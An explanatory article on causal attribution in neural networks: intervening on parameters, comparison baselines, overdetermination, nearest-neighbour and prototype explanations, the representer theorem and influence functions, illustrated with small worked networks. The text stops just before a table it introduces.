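# Which parameters cause a prediction: what example-based and post-hoc explanations leave open

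## What it means for a parameter to cause a prediction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts using example data. Large networks have billions of them. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, so it is usually unclear why a network gives the output it gives. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining single predictions. Example-based explanations present data points, usually from the training set, as the reason for a prediction. Other methods score features of the input, such as the pixels of an image, by how much they mattered. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that researchers compute them after training, for a network that was not designed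 to be interpretable. Either sort of explanation can be accurate without identifying which parameters produced the prediction.

### From training data to a prediction

A simple network with two parameters might multiply its input x by a number w1 and then multiply the result by a number w2, so its output is w1 × w2 × x. Both numbers are weights, the most common kind of parameter, and they are the same for every input. The intermediate result w1 × x is an activation, a value that the network computes afresh for each input. Real networks arrange their weights in layers, usually with a nonlinear function between layers. A component is a named part of a network together with its parameters, such as a single neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on one number.

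Suppose the training data consist of one example, the input 1 with the desired output 6. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the target, here the squared difference. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. The training procedure moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A number called the random seed determines the random starting values. Suppose the seed gives w1 = 0 and w2 = 2.24 (the square root of 5), so the output is 0 and the loss is 36. The gradient for w1 is 2 × (0 − 6) × 2.24, about −27, so w1 rises. The gradient for w2 is zero until w1 moves. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of the two weights stays at 5, and training ends at w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, where the output is 6 and the loss is 0. On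 the same data, a seed that starts the weights at 2.24 and 0 leads to w1 = 3 and w2 = 2. The two trained networks have different parameters but give the same output for every input.

The causal chain behind a prediction therefore starts with the training data, the random seed and the training procedure, which together fix the parameters. The parameters and an input together fix the activations, and these fix the prediction. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the structure that emerges during training from things that people typically specify beforehand, such as the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them, the loss and the learning algorithm. In such a network, a training example can influence a later prediction only through the parameters. So if an example did influence a prediction, some parameters must have carried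 the influence, but knowing the example is not enough to identify them.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks why a model made a prediction may want to know which training examples shaped the model, which features of the input mattered, or which parameters produced the prediction. Separate research communities study versions of these questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write all of them in one notation. A model with parameters θ gives the output f(x) for an input x, and a method assigns a score to each input feature, each training point or each model component. They argue that the methods share techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in perspective. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to estimate how a prediction would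 change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

They are right about the techniques, but one answer cannot replace another, as the two-weight network shows. Without its one training example, the weights would have stayed at 0 and 2.24 and the output would have been 0. The output is also 0 if the input, w1 or w2 is set to 0. The whole output of 6 can therefore be attributed to the example, to the input or to either weight. The input's score is also the same whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2, so it does not show which of these two networks is running.

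Kästner and Crook describe a case in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone because someone had stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the decisive region but does not explain why the model relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers learned more by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

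### Interventions and comparison values

Researchers test whether something inside a network is a cause by intervening, which means setting one quantity to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system run as before. The idea comes from interventionism, a broader account of causation which holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, provided the change runs through C and not some other path. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it where the behaviour was absent produces the behaviour.

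"Removing" a parameter is not yet a definite instruction, though. The arithmetic needs some number in its place, so every causal claim about a parameter compares its actual value with another one. Common candidates are zero, an average, the value before training, and the value in another model of the same architecture. (Copying parameters across from another model while the input stays the same is known as weight patching.) For the network with w1 = 2, w2 = 3 and input 1, whose output is 6, the candidates give these results when one weight changes at a time:

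| Comparison value | Output with new w1 | Effect of w1 | Output with new w2 | Effect of w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Average of the two weights (2.5) | 7.5 | −1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Value before training (0 and 2.24) | 0 | 6 | 4.47 | 1.53 |
| Value in the other trained network (3 and 2) | 9 | −3 | 4 | 2 |

Compared with zero, the two weights matter equally. Compared with their values before training, w1 contributed about four times as much as w2, which is a reasonable description of what training changed. Compared with the other trained network, w1 appears to lower the output, although copying both weights across at once would leave it at exactly 6. None of these comparisons is the single correct one, so a claim that "w1 contributed 6" is incomplete unless it states the comparison.

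No comparison value is neutral. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that setting an activation to zero is generally not a principled choice unless zero is the default value for that unit. An average can be just as odd. Mueller repeats an example from the researcher Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which no input ever produces. A parameter also has no natural average, because its value doesn't vary from input to input as an activation does. Any average has to be taken over other parameters or over other trained networks.

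*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into contributions from its input features, points out that most of these methods similarly compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. The resulting scores are causal only under assumptions about how the data arise, which researchers rarely state.

### Two small networks where single removals mislead

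In the product network, with w1 = 2, w2 = 3 and x = 1, zeroing either weight removes all 6 units of output, so the separate effects add up to 12, twice the actual output. Each weight is necessary, but neither is sufficient against a background of zeros, because restoring only one weight still gives an output of 0. These experiments do not determine how much of the 6 is due to each weight, just as no definite share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

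Suppose a network adds w1 × x and w2 × x and answers "yes" when the sum is above 2. With w1 = w2 = 3 and x = 1, the sum is 6. Zeroing either weight leaves a sum of 3, so the answer is still "yes", but zeroing both gives 0 and changes the answer to "no". Each weight is sufficient for the "yes" but not necessary, so a researcher who tests one weight at a time will conclude that neither had anything to do with the answer.

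Part of the trouble in this threshold network comes from replacing weights with zero. Setting w1 to −1 or lower brings the sum down to 2 or less and flips the answer, so w1 is a cause on the interventionist criterion. Another part comes from measuring the answer instead of the sum. Zeroing each weight lowers the sum by exactly 3, so the effects on the sum add up to 6, as one would hope.

Philosophers call the threshold case overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. Mueller argues that because networks contain a lot of redundancy, experiments on one component at a time will systematically miss causes. A related problem is preemption, in which an active cause suppresses a backup that shows up only after someone disables the main cause. It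 is less clear how often plain overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it there, and that several causes of one effect more often add up, in which case each one's contribution can be measured.

The product and threshold networks behave roughly like the logical gates AND and OR, and the remedy depends on which gate is present. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) analyze both gates for this technique, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose two components feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, corrupting any one of the three components in a working run changes the output, so corruption finds them all, while restoring one component at a time in a broken run finds only the last. If either input is enough, restoring finds all three and corrupting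 finds only the last. Mueller likewise recommends trying both directions. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can't tell whether the list of causes is complete.

Automatic search methods also face this problem. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) built a tiny transformer (the architecture behind most language models) containing an OR gate. The gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are 0 or 1 and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They tested three methods for finding a circuit, meaning the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, and none identified both inputs to the gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour as faithfully as possible needs only one connection from each OR gate. A circuit can therefore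 reproduce the behaviour while omitting an active cause.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, can still divide the credit by averaging what each part adds over all the orders in which the parts could join. With zero as the comparison value, it assigns 3 of the 6 units to each weight in the product network and half of the "yes" to each weight in the threshold network. Both splits are even, although the product network needs both weights and the threshold network needs only one. The shares therefore don't show this difference, which a person would want to know before changing a parameter. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of problem in statistics, where the task is to divide responsibility between two factors after the outcome has happened.

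### Levels of causal question, and identifiability

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a language model that refuses harmful requests. An association question is whether certain activations tend to occur together with refusals. An intervention question is whether setting those activations to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual question is whether, for a particular prompt that got a harmful answer, a different activation would have produced a refusal. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. For example, if a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusals but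 does not necessarily cause them.

Joshi and colleagues checked how well the field follows this rule. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They describe these as potential gaps between claim and evidence because the count depends on how one interprets ordinary verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual claim.

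Parameters are hard to fit into this scheme. A parameter is fixed within a trained model, so it cannot correlate with anything the model does. The level of association therefore provides no evidence about its causal role, which has to be studied by changing the parameter or comparing different models. The usual causal model of a network also doesn't treat parameters as variables. In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026), the variables are the layers and outputs, the particular input is an outside factor, and the weights are part of the equations that connect them. To ask what a weight caused, we first have to make it a variable that can be set.

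Once that is done, some counterfactual questions are easy to answer. Joshi and colleagues warn that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and this seems right for claims about concepts such as honesty, since there is no agreed list of a model's concepts. But we can verify a claim about w1 in a deterministic network by rerunning it on the same input with w1 set to zero and everything else unchanged. In the product network, the output would have been 0. Counterfactuals about training are harder because the prediction without a given example depends on whether the random seed and the order of the remaining examples stay the same, and different choices can lead to different parameters.

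Even the right kind of experiment may leave several possible answers. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence narrows it to one answer. Suppose someone sees only the inputs and outputs of the product network, where the output is always six times the input. The weights could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 1 and 6, so only their product is identifiable from this evidence. Measuring the activation w1 × x for any nonzero input would identify both weights.

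Anyone who has a real network's model file can read the values of its weights, but the role those weights play may not be identifiable. Joshi and colleagues note that different circuits can implement the same input-output behaviour, and that finding one that works does not show it is the only one.

### Mechanistic and other explanations

Philosophers of science would class the question of which parameters caused a prediction as a request for a mechanism. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts mechanistic explanations with three other types. Statistical explanations cite something that changes the probability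 of the outcome, as when hot weather goes with ice cream sales. The other two types appeal to purpose (the heart is there to pump blood) and to general laws. A correct causal relation between input and output is also not enough to give a mechanism. For example, a randomised trial can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how the drug works.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon also distinguished two kinds of explanation that map fairly well onto training data and parameters. An etiological explanation gives an event's causal history, such as that a balloon expanded because somebody heated it. A constitutive explanation describes the event's inner workings, such as that the molecules in the balloon moved faster and hit its wall harder. Training examples and the input are part of a prediction's causal history, while the parameters are part of its inner workings. The match is imperfect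 because many philosophers don't consider the relation between a part and its whole causal, whereas a weight counts as a cause of the output under the interventionist criterion.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes the search for mechanisms in neural networks as breaking the system into parts, matching operations to those parts and, where possible, reassembling the findings into a working model. A full list of parts is only a start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know every weight of a network exactly and can intervene on the network at any point, but still do not understand the system as a whole.

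## Explanations that show similar or representative examples

The simplest example-based explanations show data points that are similar to the input or typical of its class. Methods differ in how they choose these points, and some don't use the network's parameters at all.

### Nearest neighbours

One way to find similar examples is to compare raw inputs, for instance by adding up the squared differences between the pixels of two images. This method doesn't use the model, so it would return the same images for a trained network and an untrained one. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that recent methods therefore use the model, often by measuring distances between its activations.

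Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network, freeze its weights, and store the activations that each training image produces at one chosen layer. For a new image, they compute the activations at the same layer and retrieve the k training images whose stored activations are most similar. Those images are the explanation, and their most common label is the prediction.

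The examples retrieved depend heavily on the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues used ResNet18, an image classifier in which they counted 20 convolutional layers, and retrieved ten neighbours for a photograph of a blue car. The earliest layers returned images with similar colours and textures, and the middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles more generally, some of which looked quite unlike the original. At layer 15, the neighbours included images from several other classes. The same prediction can therefore have up to 20 different lists of examples, and the procedure provides no basis for choosing one as the explanation.

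Retrieval at layer 14 uses only the parameters that produce the activations at that layer. Replacing every later weight with a random number would wreck the network's predictions, but the method would still retrieve the same ten images. The two-weight network from the previous section has the same problem. Its activation is w1 × x, so w2 has no effect on which training inputs are nearest. The value of w1 hardly matters either, since multiplying all activations by 2 or by 3 doesn't change their order of distance. The networks with weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) therefore always retrieve the same neighbours.

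### Prototypes and mixtures

Prototypes are a small set of examples that represent a whole dataset or class. ProtoSelect, one of the methods that Poché and colleagues describe, draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate example. It then looks for a small set of prototypes whose balls leave few points uncovered and cover few points from other classes. Another method, MMD-critic, also returns "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

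Most of these methods use no model parameters. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, object that the resulting explanations concern the training dataset, not a particular trained model. Researchers can make the explanations depend on the model by choosing prototypes according to the activations they produce in it, or by building a network around prototypes from the start. ProtoPNet, for example, stores its prototypes as weights, compares image patches with them and multiplies the similarities by other learned weights to score each class. Its prototypes are parameters, but they belong to a different network from the one a post-hoc explanation would describe.

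*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which explains an input as a mixture of examples. The user picks a set of examples, called the corpus. The method computes the activations of the last hidden layer for the input and for every corpus example. It then searches for weights between 0 and 1, adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of the corpus activations as close as possible to the input's activations. SimplEx requires the network's last step to be linear, so the same weights carry over to the outputs. For example, if the mixture is 60% of one patient with a score of 2 and 40% of another with a score of 7, its output score is 4. The closer the mixture's activations are to the input's, the better the corpus represents the input.

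On a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, SimplEx reproduced both activations and outputs almost perfectly from a corpus of 100 patients, with about five patients in each mixture. SimplEx uses all the parameters up to the last hidden layer, but it doesn't use the final layer's weights to search for the mixture.

The corpus also need not come from the training data. Crabbé and colleagues trained a risk model on American patients and used it on a British patient, whom it misclassified. When they used an American corpus, the explanation was a mixture of very similar patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly, so the prediction looked sound. When they used a British corpus, the most relevant patient was one the model had misclassified, which gave a doctor good reason to distrust the prediction. The British explanation was more useful, even though no British patient's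 data had influenced the model's parameters.

### The representer theorem

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that connects training examples with actual weights. Let W be the weights of the last layer and hᵢ the activations that feed into it for training example i. The layer computes the scores W hᵢ, which a further fixed function usually turns into probabilities. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the gradient for W satisfies

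(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ hᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0,

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to its scores. Solving for W gives

W = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn).

Multiplying both sides by the activations hₜ of a new input gives its scores:

W hₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢᵀ hₜ).

The last layer's weights are thus a weighted sum of training activations, so the prediction is a sum with one term per training example. Each term multiplies αᵢ, which doesn't depend on the new input, by the similarity between the training example's activations and the new input's. Positive terms raise the score for a class and negative terms lower it.

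In the two-weight network, suppose w1 stays at 2 and only w2 is trained, on the single example (input 1, target 6), with λ = 1. The penalised loss, (2 × w2 − 6)² + w2², is lowest at w2 = 2.4, where the output is 4.8. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (4.8 − 6) = −2.4, so α is 1.2. Multiplying α by the activation gives 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, which equals w2, as the theorem requires. Multiplying by the activation again gives the output of 4.8. The example fully accounts for w2, but the activation of 2 comes from w1, which is taken as given in the theorem.

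The same holds for a deep network, where W may be a tiny fraction of the parameters. Yeh and colleagues note that one can apply the theorem to an earlier layer by treating that layer as the output, but this again explains only one layer's weights and takes all the layers before it as given. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists the dependence on the final layer's representation as the method's drawback. Poché and colleagues cite findings that networks do not memorise examples in the last layer, which casts doubt on whether it is a good place to look for relevant examples.

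The penalty is also essential. Without it, w2 would reach 3, the gradient of the loss would vanish and the formula for α would divide zero by zero. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with it, while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. On a standard set of small photographs, the sum over training examples then matched the model's output with a correlation of almost 1, although it still explains the refitted layer rather than the original one.

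Even when the theorem holds exactly, a term in the sum does not measure the effect of removing that example. Suppose the training data contain the example (1, 6) twice. The average loss is the same as before, so w2 is still 2.4 and the output is still 4.8. Each copy has α = 0.6 and contributes 2.4 to the output, but training without one of them would still give 4.8. This is the overdetermination problem again, with two training examples in place of two weights.

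### Beyond the last layer

In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) extended the idea to other notions of similarity. They set out conditions that scores for training examples should meet, such as that an example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other prediction. They proved that scores meet five of these conditions exactly when they have the form α × K, where α is the training example's general importance and K is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two data points. Representer points and influence functions both have this form, with different kernels.

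One of these kernels, the neural tangent kernel, uses every layer. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to each parameter at both data points, multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the products. Tsai and colleagues compared it with last-layer similarity, computing α the same way for both. They removed the training examples that each method scored as most opposed to a prediction and measured how much the prediction score rose. On small photographs, the average rise was 3.26 with the all-layer kernel and 2.26 with the last-layer one. On comments labelled for toxicity, the averages were 2.08 and 1.34, and on handwritten digits they were nearly equal. So, at least in these small three-layer networks, the earlier layers contain information about which examples matter that the last layer lacks.

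An explanation may use every parameter without identifying the important ones. In the network with weights 2 and 3, the gradients at input 1 are 3 for w1 and 2 for w2, so the similarity of that input to itself is 9 + 4 = 13. Swapping the weights gives 4 + 9 = 13. Each parameter's term differs between the two networks, but the similarity score is only the sum of the terms.

### Wrapper boxes

One can replace a network's last step with something simpler instead of explaining it. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model on a task as usual, then extract the activations just before its output layer for all training examples. They fit one of three simple classifiers to those activations. The first takes a vote among the five nearest training examples. The second is a decision tree, which takes a vote among the training examples in the same leaf as the input. The third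 divides the training data into a few clusters and assigns the majority label of the closest one. Given the activations, a user who sees all the examples counted in the vote sees exactly what determined the result.

Su and colleagues compared these wrappers with the original networks on recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI). The table shows the original networks' accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points with each wrapper.

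| Task and network | Original | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART | 80.85 | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.77 | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.38 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.28 | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.75 | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.85 | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

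Accuracy falls only slightly, but it doesn't reflect some larger changes. With DeBERTa, for instance, the decision tree caught noticeably fewer of the toxic statements.

The wrapper and the network can have similar accuracy and still make different predictions. BART was wrong on about 19% of the toxicity test and its nearest-neighbour wrapper on about 18%. If they erred on different statements, they would disagree on about 37% of the test. Su and colleagues say that their explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network. When they wrapped larger language models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, which had not been trained on the task, the wrappers were much more accurate than the models' own answers, so the predictions must often have differed. The procedure of Dong and colleagues is also a wrapper, and on handwritten digits it was more accurate than ResNet18 for nearly every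 layer it used.

If an organisation uses the wrapper itself to make decisions, none of this is a problem, and people can contest a decision by challenging the examples behind it. Su and colleagues tested how many training examples they had to delete to reverse a decision. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper, they always found a set that worked, with a median size of 211 on the toxicity task. Only five examples vote on each decision, but when those five are deleted, the next nearest examples replace them and usually have the same label. The five are the active causes of the decision and the others are backups, much like the preemption that Mueller describes inside networks.

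The deletions also removed examples only from the wrapper's store. The network had already learned from all of them, and its activations stayed fixed. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the wrapper would have decided if the network had been trained without the deleted examples.

### Choosing a few examples to show

Some methods score every training example, but a person can read only a handful, so the highest-scoring examples are usually the ones shown. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests whether these make a good set. Schoenegger and Roth took the gradient of the loss for the output they wanted to explain, which has one number for each parameter under study. They then tried to rebuild it as a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients, and scored each set by how close the result came. They report these scores in decibels,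 where 0 means that the examples do no better than a list of zeros and each additional 10 decibels divides the squared error by ten.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned three small language models, with half a billion to one billion parameters, on a set of instructions and answers. For 1,000 test cases, they chose sets of ten from about 87,000 training examples. The sets with the largest estimated influence scored around −22 decibels on average for both estimation methods, which corresponds to a squared error more than 150 times that of a list of zeros. Random examples scored better, at −2.6, and those with the least estimated influence scored better still, at −0.1.

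Part of this ranking probably comes from the scoring rule. The weights in the average cannot be negative and must add up to one, so an average of large gradients that point in unrelated directions overshoots badly, while an average of tiny gradients stays close to zero and scores just below 0 decibels. The low score is still a reason for caution about the top-ranked examples, because these lists also contained near-duplicates and examples that are influential for almost any output. A selection rule that balanced influence against coverage of different kinds of examples improved the scores by a few decibels, but they stayed far below those of random sets.

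The best sets came from BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It uses none of the model's parameters, and its top ten scored +22 decibels. Schoenegger and Roth then trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and measured whether its original output became more likely than after a step on random ones. The correlation between this difference in likelihood and the score was negligible across all sets, at 0.09, but it was 0.58 among sets that scored above 0 decibels. High-scoring examples thus tend to support the output when the model trains on them again, but Schoenegger and Roth acknowledge that the same examples may have had little or no influence the first time.

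### Practical value, and why similarity is association

One reason to show people examples is that people commonly reason from past cases. Another is that similar examples convinced people more than other explanations did in user studies cited by Poché and colleagues. But the evidence is mixed, as Su and colleagues list several studies in which people preferred other kinds of explanation.

Examples also help find errors in data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse images, which reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 55%. They then simulated a person who checks and corrects images in order of the size of α. This uncovered wrong labels as quickly as influence functions did, and both did better than checking at random. This makes sense because α is proportional to the gradient of an example's loss, which is large when the model's prediction differs from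 the label. In another experiment, a network misclassified 12 images of antelopes as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12, and each of the four showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. These wrong labels are a plausible explanation for the mistake and a good reason to inspect the labels, but confirming the explanation would require correcting or removing those images and retraining the network.

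Similarity alone is evidence at the lowest of Pearl's levels, association. A retrieval method compares the activations that the same fixed weights produce for two inputs, without changing the training data, parameters or activations. The activations are similar because the inputs share something that those weights respond to, and this would be true even if the network had never been trained on the retrieved example. If someone adds a copy of the test image to the stored collection after training, it will be the nearest neighbour, at distance zero, although it had no part in setting any parameter. Schoenegger and Roth note that training on contrasting or otherwise dissimilar examples can also reduce the loss on a given output, so an important cause may not appear among the neighbours.

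It may be unclear what makes two examples similar to the model. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person assumes that the colour matters but the model relies on the shape. They describe a method that settles such cases by changing an image's hue or shape and measuring how much the similarity score changes. This method intervenes on the input rather than on a parameter.

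## Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions estimate the effect of reweighting one training example. The formula comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, measuring this effect directly for every example would require a separate training run for each one. The formula replaces those runs with a calculation on the trained model.

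### From a reweighted example to a changed prediction

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and suppose training has found the parameters θ* at which J is lowest. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on that example. The best parameters now depend on ε, and for each value of ε the gradient at those parameters must be zero:

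∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. This change is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. It can also include parameters for which the example's gradient is zero, because they readjust when other parameters change.

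The second half of the derivation is the chain rule. For any quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as an output or the loss on a test example,

df/dε = ∇f(θ*)ᵀ dθ/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Removing z from the training set corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated effect of removal is this derivative times −1/N.

The parameters are an intermediate step in this calculation. The derivative dθ/dε has one entry for each parameter, and the influence score is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the sensitivity of f to that parameter. In practice, researchers may never compute dθ/dε. For one prediction and many training examples, it takes less computation to calculate ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ once and multiply it by each example's gradient. This gives the scores without working out how any example would change the parameters.

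### A case with two weights

Suppose a model outputs w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and its training inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the targets 1, 1 and 3. No weights fit all three. Least squares gives w1 = w2 = 4/3, so the prediction for the test input (1, 0) is 4/3. The model is small enough to retrain by hand, so we can compare the influence estimates with the actual changes in the prediction.

| Removed example | Retrained weights | True change in prediction | Estimated change in weights | Estimated change in prediction |
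|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), target 1 | (2, 1) | +2/3 | (+2/9, −1/9) | +2/9 |
| (0, 1), target 1 | (1, 2) | −1/3 | (−1/9, +2/9) | −1/9 |
| (1, 1), target 3 | (1, 1) | −1/3 | (−1/9, −1/9) | −1/9 |

For the third example, the model outputs 8/3 where the target is 3, an error of −1/3. With half the squared error as the loss, the example's gradient is −1/3 for each weight. The inverse Hessian of the average loss has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying it by the gradient also gives −1/3 for each weight. Dividing by N = 3 gives the estimated shift of −1/9.

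The estimate is a third of the true change because the formula uses the slope at the trained weights, and the slope changes as the example is removed. If the third example has weight c, both model weights equal (1 + 3c)/(1 + 2c), whose slope rises from 1/9 at c = 1 to 1 at c = 0. Removing a third of the data is a large change. If the training set contained each example 100 times, removing one copy of the third would lower the prediction by 1/894, close to the estimate of 1/900. Even with only three examples, the estimates have the right signs and are in the right order.

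Removing the third example changes both weights by the same amount, but only the change in w1 affects the prediction, because the test input multiplies w2 by zero. The score of −1/9 doesn't show this. For the test input (1, −1), the score would be zero because the two changes cancel. A researcher who saw only that zero might think the example had no effect on the model.

Setting w1 to zero in the finished model lowers the prediction by 4/3. This is consistent with the change of −1/3, which compares the finished model with one retrained without the example, where w1 is 1 rather than 0. The fall of 4/3 reflects how the prediction uses the whole weight, while the change of −1/3 reflects what one example contributed to that weight.

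### One example for many predictions

An example that changes the parameters a lot will affect many predictions, including unrelated ones. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the examples with the highest influence were often mislabelled or unusual. They trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. They found only 2,704 different training images, and the model gave the labels of these images an average probability of 0.17. In one illustration, a single high-loss image ranked first for a whole row of different test digits.

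Relative influence corrects for this by dividing each influence score by the length of the parameter change that the example would cause. In the two-weight case, the second and third examples have the same ordinary influence, −1/9. The estimated weight change has a length of about 0.25 for the second and 0.16 for the third, so relative influence ranks the third higher. On the digits, this correction raised the number of different top images to 8,582 and the average probability to 0.93. When a network that guessed the language of surnames classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, ordinary influence returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, while relative influence returned names ending in "kov".

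Barshan and colleagues retrained the digit classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images, keeping the random seed fixed. Removing the top example by ordinary influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, against 0.0084 for relative influence, a difference within the margin of error. However, removing the ordinary-influence example moved the parameters about ten times as far. Both kinds of example affect the prediction about equally, but relative influence tends to pick ones that affect little else. That probably makes it better for explaining why the model made this prediction rather than another, while the outliers picked by ordinary influence are more useful for finding bad data.

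### What the estimate approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated the resulting difference between influence estimates and the effect of retraining into five parts.

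The first part arises because a large network usually has many equally good solutions. Retraining from scratch may reach a different one, whereas the formula covers only solutions near the current one. The second comes from damping. A network's Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal, which is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. The third arises when people stop training early, as they normally do. Retraining without an example then also means training longer on all the others, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the removed example. The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense, because the formula is a linear approximation of a nonlinear response and software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

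Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples one at a time and measured each part. In neural networks of every kind they tried, from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts dominated. (In the two-weight case, where none of those three arises, the whole gap comes from the straight line.) They also proposed a quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained parameters θˢ, it is the θ that minimises

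(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

D measures how far the new output on a training input is from the old output. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared difference. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z. The PBRF is therefore the result of raising a trained model's loss on one example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to their original values.

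The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three other ways of computing the change in test loss, for five networks trained on handwritten digits.
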